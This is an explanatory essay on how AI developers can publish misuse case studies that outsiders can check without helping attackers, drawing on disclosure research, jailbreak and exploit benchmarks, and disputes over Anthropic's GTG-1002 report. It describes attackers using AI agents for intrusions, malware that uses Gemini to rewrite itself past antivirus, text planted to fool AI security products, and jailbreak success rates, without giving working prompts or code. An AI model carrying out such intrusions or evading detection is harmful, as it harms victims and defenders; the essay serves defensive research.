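# Publishing AI misuse case studies that outsiders can check without helping attackers

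## What a misuse case study claims, and what checking it means

A misuse case study is an AI developer's published account of how people such as hackers, fraudsters, propagandists or weapons researchers used its model for harm. It usually describes who they were, what they asked the model for, what came of it and how the company stopped them. OpenAI began publishing these accounts in early 2024, and Anthropic and Google now do so too. Most of the writers are the companies' threat intelligence staff, who look for abusive accounts and ban them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine months of this work, in fields from hacking to biology. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and warned that they were not typical, so readers can't use them to estimate how common misuse is.

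Most of the evidence sits on the developer's own servers. The central record is the transcript of a session, which contains the prompts, the model's replies and its tool calls (the commands it issues to other software). The developer also holds account records, such as the email address used to register, billing details for paying customers, and the time and network address of each login. Investigators then look for matches outside the developer's systems. In the phishing case in OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that reportedly also sent phishing messages. Google has access to more outside evidence than most developers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on both its Gemini models and Mandiant, the Google business that companies call in after a break-in, whose staff see the victim's side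 of an attack.

Outsiders normally see almost none of this. Transcripts contain the private data of users and victims, and sometimes a usable description of the attack. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes the same gap in public databases of AI accidents. Reporting is voluntary, so entries usually leave out sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought (its written reasoning). According to the paper, an investigator would need activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the agent's tools. The paper is about finding the causes of accidents, but someone checking a misuse claim would ask for much the same things.

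Sometimes the developer also sees only part of the activity. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude sent its traffic through a zero-data-retention service, which hid the content. Actors also spread their work over several companies' products. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a likely Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other models.

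### Six claims in one story

A case study reads as one story, but it contains several claims, and they need different evidence. Suppose an invented developer, Larkspur, publishes this:

> In March we found a campaign of fake invoices aimed at small manufacturers. A gang known as Grey Heron ran it. Our model wrote the emails and a script that sorted the replies. This let two people do the work of ten. Eleven companies paid a total of $600,000. We banned the accounts and the campaign ended.

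| Claim | Larkspur's version | What would check it |
|---|---|---|
| The activity took place | Fake invoices went out in March | Copies of the emails, from companies that received them |
| A named actor did it | Grey Heron ran the campaign | Login and registration records, matched to traces of the gang's earlier crimes |
| The model did certain things | It wrote the emails and a script | The transcript |
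| The model contributed a stated share | Two people did the work of ten | The gang's output before it had the model, or with other tools |
| Stated harm followed | Eleven companies lost $600,000 | Bank records, police complaints, the companies' own word |
| The response worked | The campaign ended | Later sightings of the gang, or their absence, on any platform |

Copies of the emails would not show who sent them or whether a model wrote any part of them. The transcript would show whether a model wrote them, but not whether anyone sent them.

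Real case studies also combine claims that outsiders can check with claims they can't. Anthropic matched a post on Sputnik Africa's X account word for word to text that Claude had written for a Russian state-media operation, and included an archive link. Anyone can read the post, but only Anthropic can produce the transcript that ties it to Claude.

Naming the actor often depends on small signs. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes accounts that drafted emails in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy. The users prompted in Simplified Chinese characters, which are standard on the mainland, while Hong Kong typically uses Traditional ones, and they were mostly active in mainland business hours. These signs are decent evidence of the users' country but weak evidence of which office they worked for, and someone who wanted to look like a mainland operator could fake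 all of them. Account records can also point to an innocent party. Anthropic found criminals and a lone hacktivist running attacks with stolen API keys, the credentials a customer's software uses to access the model, so the traffic appeared to come from the keys' rightful owners. Outside investigators can help, as in a case from the Central African Republic where the research project All Eyes on Wagner independently confirmed who the people were.

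A case study needs to separate what the model did from what the people did. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. A headline about "AI-enabled" propaganda would have badly misdescribed this case. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) separates the two well, under the headings "AI activity" and "Non-AI activity".

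Evidence of harm tends to be thin because the developer can't see what an operation does after it leaves the platform. Anthropic acknowledges this for influence operations and uses public reporting and other companies' data to follow them further. In its February report, OpenAI estimated that one Cambodian romance scam was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month. The estimate relied mainly on what the scammers had typed into ChatGPT, and OpenAI could not verify their figures. Scammers may well inflate their results in status reports to their bosses. The evidence was firmer for a second scam, in which the fraudsters posed as lawyers recovering lost money, because the FBI and at least one impersonated law firm had issued public warnings.

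Influence campaigns leave more public evidence, which outsiders can check if the developer tells them where to look. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covers a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one that used seven invented journalists. Some of the Russian falsehoods spread far enough to draw fact-checks and official denials, as Antoniuk reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI also counted nearly 100 articles under the invented Iranian bylines but named none of the outlets that ran them, so its report gives outsiders no articles to check.

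A ban, even a fully documented one, is poor evidence that the misuse ended, so the word "disrupted" can mislead. In its chapter on conventional weapons, Anthropic defines it as banning every account it could link to the actor, "which shut down the whole operation." Yet in one of those cases, a cell in Yemen was writing guidance software for rockets, and by the time of the ban it had already built an offline simulation toolkit that did not need Claude. The operator of the virologists' platform was back within days. Anthropic deserves credit for volunteering both facts.

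### Two meanings of "uplift"

Developers use the term "uplift" for claims like Larkspur's "two people did the work of ten". Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm people caused with AI than they would have caused without it, and looks at speed, scale and depth. A plainer name for this is *model contribution*, or how much the AI added to the original attack. Security writers also worry about *attacker uplift*, which is different. It means what a hostile reader can do, or do more easily, because of what the developer published.

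How much a model contributed to a misuse case can be unrelated to how much the details would teach an attacker. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, a researcher used two of the company's weakest models to plan experiments on bird flu. Anthropic judged the models' contribution to be mainly clerical, but it withheld the research techniques because a full account of the planned experiments might teach a reader something dangerous. In another case, a Kenyan operator had Claude write political tweets in batches of exactly 50. Claude supplied most of the volume, but a reader would learn almost nothing from the details.

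Model contribution is the hardest of the six claims to check, even for someone with every transcript, because it depends on what would have happened without the model. Anthropic writes that a hacktivist, several criminals and a state espionage operator each ran campaigns that a year earlier would have taken many skilled people. The hacktivist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets, so this judgment may well be right, but an outsider could test it only by asking experienced intruders or investigators what the same work used to require.

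Some evidence indicates that AI matters less than a quick reading suggests. OpenAI found that posts from a single AI-written batch drew anywhere from almost no views to tens of thousands, and attributed the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them. Antoniuk reported that much of what the Russian front organization in Latin America published seemed to be original research by local employees who did not know whom they were working for.

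### Who reads case studies, and what they need to check

Anthropic wrote for other developers, governments, civil society, and the people who defend networks. Network defenders have the most concrete needs. They want *indicators of compromise*, which are technical traces, such as a file's fingerprint, a network address or a domain, that show a given attacker has touched a system. They also want the attacker's *tactics, techniques and procedures*, the habits that stay the same when the files and addresses change. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes how Anthropic mapped 832 banned accounts onto known tactics. About two-thirds of the accounts had used AI to write malware, and 6.5% had used it to help them move around inside a network they had already broken into. Defenders can use these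 figures to plan without knowing who was behind the accounts. Their main worry is whether the indicators are real and still current.

Possible victims have a narrower question, which is whether they were attacked. For Larkspur's manufacturers, the subject line of the fake invoice is much more useful in answering it than the name Grey Heron.

To find out whether the same people are on their platforms, other developers need account details and patterns of behavior more than a polished narrative. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after OpenAI passed on a tip about an offender who had returned to OpenAI's platform.

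Policymakers care most about how much the model contributed and whether the response worked, because a case for new rules depends on those two claims. These claims also have the weakest public evidence. The wider public mostly has to decide whether to believe the company at all.

### Reasons to exaggerate, reasons to withhold

That decision is harder because developers have a stake in the answer. *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem*, by the market-research firm Forrester, calls these publications marketing. Lack of trust holds back AI sales to businesses, and a case study lets a company show that it noticed an abuse, intervened and added guardrails. Forrester still defends the practice, because only the model's provider can see this activity and security teams that dismiss the accounts as hype will miss real warnings.

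A dramatic case makes the developer look good both for building a powerful model and for catching the intruder. Being first also attracts attention, and Anthropic put that claim in the title of *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Sometimes the company is a party to the dispute. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers Chinese accounts that criticized American data centers, which OpenAI's business depends on, and others that spread false claims about a leak of ChatGPT user data. Readers have reason to be wary of that report, but OpenAI does not seem to have exaggerated. It gave the activity the lowest of six grades on the Breakout Scale, a standard measure of how far an influence operation spreads, and admitted that it could not establish exactly whom some of the operators worked for.

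Developers also have mixed motives for withholding details. They may want to protect users' privacy, hide how they detect abuse, or avoid teaching the attack. They may also fear lawsuits or the embarrassment of showing how long their safeguards failed. Anthropic left out the names of the scientists in its biology cases because it did not assert that they meant harm and thought that naming them could put them at risk. That is a good reason, but outsiders can't tell from an omission alone whether the reason behind it was good. Published cases also leave out any misuse the developer never noticed.

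### Artifacts, and two questions to ask of each

A developer that wants to be believed can release evidence along with its account. An *artifact* is any piece of evidence that supports a case study, whether published with it or kept private, such as a log excerpt or an outsider's signed statement.

Many of them involve a *hash*, a short fixed-length fingerprint computed from data. Any change to the data changes the hash, so two people can check whether they have the same file by comparing a few dozen characters. Larkspur could also publish the hash of a transcript that it keeps secret, which is called a *hash commitment*. If the transcript ever becomes public, anyone can check that Larkspur has not altered it since publishing the hash. A *zero-knowledge proof* uses more elaborate cryptography to prove that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data.

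Other artifacts depend on people. An *attestation* is a statement about unpublished evidence, signed by an outside examiner who has seen it. A *trusted party* is a company, agency or sharing group that receives the details in confidence, often under an *embargo*, an agreed period of keeping them private. Software security has an established practice of this kind called *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes after a fix or a deadline.

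Two questions help to sort good artifacts from bad ones.

Checks differ in which false accounts they would expose. Larkspur might have made up the whole campaign, blamed the wrong gang, or inflated the losses from a real campaign tenfold. The hash of the fake invoice would help expose an invented campaign, because manufacturers could search their mailboxes for the same file, and if nobody ever found it, Larkspur would have to explain why. The hash wouldn't reveal that Larkspur had blamed the wrong gang or inflated the losses. An examiner who read the transcript could catch a lie about what the model wrote but still wouldn't know what anyone paid.

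The risk of publishing a detail depends on what it would let a hostile reader do that they could not do before. Several of the hackers in Anthropic's cases used PentAGI, an attack framework that anyone can download, so naming it gives attackers little help. Publishing a prompt that still gets past a model's safeguards could give them an ability they lacked. The risk also depends on who is reading. Grey Heron would learn nothing from a description of its own methods, but it could learn from an account of how Larkspur caught it.

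## Evidence on whether published detail helps attackers

Researchers have studied for more than twenty years whether publishing security details leads to more attacks. Most of their data concern vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that let an intruder do something the program should prevent. Someone finds the flaw, someone publishes a description of it, and the software's maker (the vendor) releases a fix (a patch). Attacks can begin at any point in this sequence. A flaw is a much narrower subject than a misuse case study, and none of the main studies followed attackers after an AI developer published such a case study. The studies are still useful because a description of a flaw, like a case study, reaches attackers and defenders at the same time.

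### What theory predicts

Economists have treated disclosure mainly as a way to pressure vendors. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a planner who acts for the public and gives the vendor a protected period before the details are published. The vendor then decides when to release a patch. In the model, a vendor left alone patches later than the public would want, because its customers suffer much of the damage. The planner does best by shortening the protected period, though a well-chosen delay is better than either permanent secrecy or instant publication.

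That result depends on a vendor being able to remove the danger with a patch. Larkspur, the fictional developer whose model wrote fake invoices, can ban accounts and tighten its safeguards, but it can't fix the weaknesses in how small manufacturers pay their bills.

Two of the same economists also looked at the attacker's side. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, started from a simple profit calculation. Suppose an attacker tries *k* computers at random. A share *n* of all computers has the flaw, and a share *θ* of those has the patch, so the attacker can expect *kn*(1 − *θ*) successes. If each success is worth *ρ*, each attempt costs *c*, and working attack code costs a one-off amount *C*, the expected profit is:

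*ρkn*(1 − *θ*) − *ck* − *C*

Publishing a description of a flaw saves attackers work, which lowers *C*, and tells more of them that the flaw exists. It also prompts users to protect themselves, which raises *θ* and reduces the number of successful attacks. The net effect could help or hinder attackers, so the three economists then collected data.

How much a description helps an attacker also depends on what the attacker could find without it. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models a game between vendors, users and a hacker. In this model, disclosure can be the best policy only if the hacker can search for new flaws with little effort, because keeping one flaw secret does little to stop a hacker who can easily find another.

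*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) applies similar reasoning to AI research. It uses the term *counterfactual possession* for cases where attackers would get the knowledge even without publication, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from other attackers. Misuse case studies are unusual because at least one attacker has already used the method, but it is uncertain how far the method would have spread if the developer had not published it.

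Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common defense of publishing that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They ask authors to make the decision they would want the whole field to make. This applies to AI developers too, since each could justify releasing a detail by saying that another developer soon will.

Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the "Goldilocks zone", and where it lies depends on what is published. An original insight helps strong attackers who lacked the idea. Finished code mostly helps weak ones, since strong attackers could write it themselves from a good description. A trained model's weights, the numbers that training produces, help people who can't afford to train the model. By this logic, if Larkspur described how a script worked, it would help different readers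 than if it printed the script.

In 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear of misuse. This provided a small test of whether attackers would be able to get what a developer withholds anyway. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version to show that an attacker could do the same, but they were copying an idea that OpenAI had already published. Shevlane and Dafoe note that many people can recreate a model from a research paper, but very few outside the field could have come up with the original insight.

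Defenders benefit from published detail only if a fix exists and can reach the people who need it. Vendors can often patch software within weeks and install the patch automatically. Locks are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys. Some attacks on people may have no good remedy. Criminals have used AI-generated speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, which works because people reasonably treat a familiar voice as proof of identity.

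Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively argue from examples like these that publishing AI research will help attackers more than defenders in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their argument is sensible, but no measurements support it. It is also about research papers, which probably teach attackers something new more often than incident reports do.

Defensive knowledge may also help attackers. Researchers built Grover, a model that writes fake news, so that they could study such articles. When they filtered Grover's articles through their own detector, the ones that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. An attacker with a copy of the detector could filter articles in the same way. In a misuse case study, the account of how the developer noticed the abuse is the closest equivalent to that detector.

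### Attacks before and after publication

To find out which effect is larger in practice, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang studied traffic recorded on 14 honeypots. These decoy computers have no legitimate users, so attacks on them are easy to recognize. The recordings covered nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. The researchers picked 328 flaws at random from a public database and used known attack patterns to count attempts to exploit each one. At any given time, a flaw was secret, public without a patch, or public with a patch.

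One of their comparisons takes the change in attacks on published flaws from one period to the next and subtracts the change for secret flaws, which serve as the control group. On average, publication added 0.74 attacks per computer per day, and patching a public flaw removed 0.48.

Both figures seem to be wrong because of a sign error. The paper's table shows attacks on published flaws falling from 2.24 a day in the third period to 0.28 in the fourth, but lists the change as a rise of 1.96. With the sign corrected, the same calculation gives an increase of about 0.25 for publication and almost no effect for patching.

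A regression in the same study, which controlled for lasting differences between flaws, estimated that publication added 0.11 attacks per computer per day. This estimate is very uncertain because it is the difference between two estimates with standard errors of 0.14 and 0.09. Patched flaws attracted more attacks than unpatched ones in this regression, but when it was also adjusted for the time since publication and patching, patching a known flaw cut attacks sharply. This instability is not surprising, since only 44 of the 328 flaws in the sample drew any attacks.

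When a patch came out together with the description of a flaw, the first attack followed after 16 days on average, compared with 40 days when there was no patch. Arora and colleagues infer that attackers learn how the flaw works by studying what the vendor changed. That is plausible, although the flaws that vendors patch at once may also be the ones that attackers most want to exploit.

Honeypots also attract indiscriminate attacks and miss intruders who target one particular company. They count attempts, so an increase might have done little damage if most users had patched. The random sample was drawn from flaws that eventually became public, so it excludes any that never did. Attacks on secret flaws tended to rise as publication approached, and in some cases the attacks may have led to publication by alerting someone to the flaw.

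Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, reported a far bigger jump, with the number of attacks rising by a factor of between 2 and 100,000 after disclosure. They studied *zero-day* attacks, which exploit a flaw before anyone has disclosed it publicly, using data that the antivirus company Symantec had gathered from 11 million computers. They took malicious files that Symantec had linked to known flaws and searched old download records for files with the same hash. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, 11 of which nobody had previously identified as zero-days.

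The top of that range is hard to trust because the counting method changed on the day of disclosure. Before that day, Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads, and afterwards they counted antivirus detections. Antivirus companies usually write their detection rules once a flaw is public, so their products began detecting these attacks at about the time the attacks seemed to surge. The download records also covered only files that Symantec later detected, so the earlier count misses any variant that attackers used early on and then dropped.

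Some of the rise is probably real. Before disclosure, for most of the 18 flaws, attacks had reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers, and afterwards many more kinds of malware began to use the flaws. But attackers already had every one of these flaws, and the study has no comparison group of zero-days that stayed secret. Some attackers may also speed up when they expect disclosure. Before the 2011 breach of the security company RSA, attackers sent the same malicious file to 15 organizations in the two weeks before the flaw it exploited became public.

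The study also shows how secrecy can hurt victims. These attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and the longest lasted 30 months. Until disclosure, victims had no patch or antivirus rule for the flaw.

Developers rarely choose between telling everything and telling nothing, so a comparison of two kinds of disclosure is closer to their problem. Temple University course notes summarize a 2015 study that compared full disclosure, which gives everyone the details at once, with more limited forms. Full disclosure made attacks start sooner and reach a larger share of the target systems. The total volume of attacks stayed the same because they were more intense for a while and then faded sooner. If that holds for case studies, the timing of a release matters a great deal, since victims who can protect themselves quickly will miss much of the surge. However, whoever finds a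 flaw chooses how to disclose it, and may choose differently for serious flaws than for minor ones, so the comparison is not a clean experiment.

*Evil Searching* (Moore and Clayton, 2009) found no measurable harm from publicly listing hacked websites. The paper studied sites that criminals had hacked to host phishing pages, which imitate banks and other companies to steal passwords. Within six months, 19% of these sites were hacked again. Some were on PhishTank, a list that anyone can read, and others were known only within closed communities of defenders. The sites on PhishTank were hacked again no more often than the others, even though a public list points criminals to machines with weak security.

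According to a 2009 post on the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, publicly listing hacked websites slightly lowered the rate at which they were hacked again. The explanation given is that the list also reaches people who get sites fixed, and this outweighs the help it gives to criminals. Criminals also had a better source of targets, because they were using ordinary search engines to look for vulnerable sites. Sites they found this way were hacked again at a much higher rate.

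This result is the most encouraging for anyone who wants to publish, but it covers only one kind of detail. PhishTank listed where the hacked sites were, not how to break into them. The sites were also not randomly assigned to the lists, so those listed publicly may have had more attentive owners or hosting companies.

### Experiments with language models

These data all come from a time when a person had to turn a description into an attack. Language models can now do part of that work, which lowers the cost *C* for anyone who has the description. In an early test, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4 on 15 known flaws. The model exploited 87% of them when given the published description of each flaw, and 7% without it.

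This design isolates the effect of the text much better than before-and-after counts can, because the model and the flaws stay the same. But 15 flaws is a very small sample, and GPT-4 is now outdated. It is unclear whether published descriptions would help attackers more or less with better models. Better models can find more flaws unaided, which makes any one description less valuable, but they may also need less information, so that even a vague description is enough. The test also did not cover human behavior, such as whether criminals read these descriptions and how quickly users patch.

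Anthropic lists racing to exploit newly patched flaws as a common form of opportunistic crime, and reports that criminals used Claude to scan for and exploit weak systems faster. This fits the 16-day figure from the honeypots, where attackers seemed to learn something from patches, but we can't tell from it how many of those attacks needed the published text.

A different kind of experiment tests whether attack methods still work after they become widely known. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) did this in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. They collected techniques from research papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions. They gave eight open-weight models (which anyone can download) 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm, both in plain form and disguised with the jailbreaks.

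Across the eleven techniques in the final analysis, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. It rose by about 21 percentage points on average for the three smaller models, which implies that it hardly changed on average for the five larger ones. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to the disguised requests.

Known techniques still helped attackers against some models long after publication, but helped little or not at all against others. The larger models may have resisted because developers had trained them on published jailbreaks, in which case publication helped defenders, or because they failed to understand the disguised requests. Maple and colleagues could not tell which, and they found that their automated judges tended to mark safe answers as unsafe. They tested only single prompts, so the results don't cover long conversations or agents with tools.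 They also didn't compare these techniques with ones that had stayed secret, so the experiment can't measure the effect of publication.

Their publishing choices are a useful model for case studies. They published success rates for each type of harm and each family of techniques, but shared the exact prompts, reusable templates, code and detailed settings only with authorized auditors and trusted researchers. Nobody has tested whether this is the right division, but it fits the reasoning about skill levels well, because readers learn that role-play still works on some models without getting a prompt that an unskilled attacker could paste.

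### The spread of the November 2025 operating model

In November 2025, Anthropic described how a suspected state-sponsored group organized largely autonomous attacks. AI agents did the scouting, the break-ins and the data theft, while people chose the targets and reviewed the results. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that this approach had "proliferated across every class of actors we investigated." That claim could easily be mistaken for proof that publishing methods helps them spread.

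Those classes ranged from state groups to lone hacktivists, and some of the later cases were large. A suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate then collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

The order of events is consistent with attackers reading the November account and copying it, but the approach could also have spread without it. Many programmers now hand a long task to a team of agents and check the output, and a criminal with the same tools could easily arrive at the same arrangement. The models also improved over those months, so plans that had failed in 2025 may have begun to work. Attackers also talk to each other and may have passed the approach on.

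Attackers can get these methods even more directly from public attack frameworks. Anthropic writes that PentAGI and similar tools reproduce much of the same scaffolding (the software that coordinates the agents), so their users get the operating model ready-made, without having to read about it.

After November, Anthropic's investigators knew what this kind of operation looked like, so they may also have caught cases in 2026 that they would have missed a year earlier. Anthropic's preference for notable cases also favors large autonomous operations over a criminal asking a chatbot for help with one script. The phrase "every class of actors" therefore describes the kinds of people in the investigations but doesn't give a rate of adoption before or after November.

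Anthropic may already have better evidence in its Claude transcripts. If attackers had pasted in passages of the November report, or had copied some odd feature of the original campaign that the public frameworks lack, the transcripts would show it. Readers would learn more about attacker uplift from a count of such sessions, even without any of their content, than from the broad statement that the method spread.

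The September report contains some evidence that attackers read security reports. Anthropic writes that a member of the ShinyHunters cluster appeared to collect submissions to HackerOne, a platform where outsiders report flaws to companies for a reward, while preparing attacks on specific targets. Those submissions describe weaknesses at particular companies, so they are much more specific than a general account of how AI agents can run an intrusion. The case doesn't show that the submissions made any break-in possible.

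### Which details are costly to publish

The studies differ most on how much publication raises the number of attacks. Bilge and Dumitras found increases of up to 100,000 times, while the honeypot study found small, unstable increases. The 2015 comparison found no change in the total number of attacks, and Moore and Clayton found no increase in repeat hacking.

Much of the gap comes from what each team counted. Bilge and Dumitras started with flaws that attackers were already using, while most of the flaws in the honeypot study never attracted an attack. A rise of thousands of times is also easier to reach when starting from one or two downloads. The phishing list named particular machines that someone could clean up, whereas a software flaw is present on many computers and each owner can fix only their own.

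The findings on timing are more consistent. The 2015 comparison found that full disclosure leads to earlier attacks, and the honeypots recorded first attacks sooner when a patch came with the description. A published detail therefore seems most dangerous until most potential victims have protected themselves. That may take weeks for a software flaw and may never happen for a trick that exploits ordinary human trust, although criminals usually know such tricks already.

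| Detail in a case study | Likely cost of publishing | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Working attack code, or a prompt that still gets past safeguards | High, mainly because it helps unskilled attackers | Reasoning by Shevlane and Dafoe; Maple and colleagues withheld both |
| A specific flaw that many users have not yet fixed | High at first, then falling | Earlier attacks in the 2015 comparison and the honeypot study |
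| How the developer detected the abuse | Probably high, if attackers can test against it | The Grover filtering test |
| A new idea that few attackers could have had | High where no good defense exists | Theory only |
| A general method already built into public tools | Low | Counterfactual possession; PentAGI |
| Which sites or accounts criminals had taken over | Low if someone cleans them up | Moore and Clayton |
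| Totals and success rates | Low | Reasoning only |

The evidence behind the table is uneven. The timing data come from software flaws, and the reassuring result about hacked sites comes from a single 17-year-old study. The high rating for working code is based mostly on argument, though a strong one, since code removes the step where an unskilled attacker would otherwise get stuck.

The row on detection methods may matter most for AI developers. In one of Anthropic's cases, a Russian espionage group had AI agents watch for signs that security products had recognized its malware, then rebuild the files until the products no longer recognized them. The group didn't need a published account to learn what defenders could detect. But its malware had to be caught first, and the group learned only that a file had been detected. It could have learned why from a published account.

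## Technical indicators: file hashes, addresses and domains

Threat intelligence teams publish indicators of compromise more readily than any other evidence. The list often fits on the last page of a report, and readers can use it even if they doubt the rest. Most entries are file hashes, network addresses or domain names, which defenders can look for in records the report's author has never seen.

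### How a defender uses an indicator

In July, Microsoft (2026) published a typical list of indicators from a Russian espionage campaign it named CaptiveCrunch. The attackers hijacked guest Wi-Fi at hotels and similar venues, then sent travelers to fake sign-in pages or offered them fake software updates that contained malware. Microsoft listed two file hashes, six network addresses and four domains, with the date each first appeared.

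Security software on a company's computers usually records the hash of every program it scans. A defender can search those records for the two published hashes, and a match means that the file with that hash was on that machine. The defender can also look up a hash on VirusTotal, a Google-owned service where people upload suspicious files for dozens of antivirus products to scan. The entry shows when the file was first uploaded and which products flag it.

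A network address identifies a server, and firewalls log the servers that a company's computers contact. A domain is the readable name that leads to a server, and many companies log every domain their computers look up. A match on an address or a domain is weaker evidence than a match on a hash, because an employee may have opened a fake sign-in page and closed it without signing in.

File hashes, IP addresses and domains all go out of date. A file's hash changes when the attacker alters a single byte, and the CaptiveCrunch operators had a step-by-step form for building new copies of their malware, with an option to scramble the names inside the program. They rented their servers, and a hosting company can later give the same address to an innocent customer. Their control panel could send a new list of servers to every infected computer at once. Domains take a little more effort to replace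 because the attacker needs another convincing name, but registering one costs only a few dollars.

Nine of Microsoft's twelve indicators first appeared in July, although Microsoft traced the group's AI-assisted operations back to February. Either the group replaced its equipment often, or Microsoft never found most of what the group used in the spring.

An indicator too old to block the next attack can still reveal a past one if the victim has kept its logs. Several of Microsoft's ready-made searches cover the past 30 days. The oldest address on the list dates from February, so a company worried about a trip in March would have to extend those searches.

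Microsoft also published searches for the attackers' habits. One looks for the folder where the malware installs itself. Another flags any program or archive that appears on a computer within two minutes of the automatic check devices run when they join a Wi-Fi network. Searches like these still work after the attackers build a new copy of the malware, but Microsoft warned that they also catch harmless files.

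### What publication gives away

The main drawback of publishing indicators is that the attacker reads them too. An attacker can compare them with its own records and work out which servers defenders have found and which they have missed. If investigators are still watching a server, publishing its address may end the surveillance.

How much attackers learn from published indicators depends on what they already know. The Russian group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006, whose AI agents rebuilt its malware after each detection, would learn more from a list of its servers than from a list of its file hashes. A group whose accounts the developer has banned knows it was caught, but may not know how much else the investigators found.

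Publishing hashes, addresses and domains usually helps other attackers very little, because nobody can turn a hash back into a file or learn how to break into a network from an address. But paying customers of VirusTotal can download many of the files it holds, so a hash can lead someone with the right account to working malware. An address can also be dangerous while its server is still running. Microsoft wrote that the CaptiveCrunch control panel exposed its functions without authentication, although it also described a sign-in system. If the panel was open, anyone who found it could have reached the data stolen from victims.

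### Two reports from November 2025

Publishing indicators therefore usually has little downside, and leaving them out can damage a case study. Two reports published eight days apart in November 2025 make a useful comparison.

On November 5, Google Threat Intelligence Group described five families of malware that involved AI. Four used a language model while they ran. PromptFlux used Google's Gemini to rewrite its code so that antivirus products would not recognize it. PromptSteal used a model to generate commands for collecting files, and PromptLock, a ransomware program, used one to write its scripts. QuietVault used AI tools already installed on the victim's machine to search for passwords and keys. The fifth, FruitShell, contained text meant to get past security products that use AI. Google had seen three of the five in real operations and classified PromptFlux and PromptLock as experiments.

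Outsiders could test samples of all five and were unimpressed. Ars Technica reported that even simple antivirus products detected them. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, told the site that anyone who had paid for such malware would want a refund. Google itself had noted that PromptFlux's self-rewriting function was switched off in the code.

On November 13, Anthropic described the largely autonomous attacks whose methods it later found many other groups using. It called the attackers GTG-1002 and believed the Chinese state sponsored them. They had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins and wrote that AI had carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

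Forrester's *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act* called this use of AI much more sophisticated than the malware in Google's report. But Anthropic's thirteen-page report contained no hashes, addresses or domains. The group had relied mainly on open-source security tools, and The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Anthropic did not name any of them.

### The dispute over GTG-1002

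Beaumont was as critical of Anthropic as he had been of Google's malware. "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report," he wrote in a post quoted in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, adding that defenders could already detect the techniques Anthropic described. A security consultant quoted by The Stack put the report at "90% Flex 10% Value". An offensive-security specialist who goes by djnn listed what a threat report normally contains, such as domains, file hashes and the origin of phishing emails, and found none of it in Anthropic's. Djnn also asked how an incident response team was supposed to recognize an AI agent in its network.

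Other critics doubted the story itself. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he refused to believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than anyone else could. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose a closely monitored American model when they could build their own, and suggested they wanted to be seen. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence.

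*An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025), an article by a University of Melbourne academic, reported that some respected experts took Anthropic's report as a warning to invest in defense at once, while many people in the industry thought AI's actual role was unclear. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that independent researchers disputed the claim that the automation was unprecedented.

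Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the indicators existed and that Anthropic had given them to technology firms, research labs and others it had information-sharing agreements with. "It's just not something that we wanted to share with the general public," he told CyberScoop. The article doesn't quote anyone who had received and tested the indicators.

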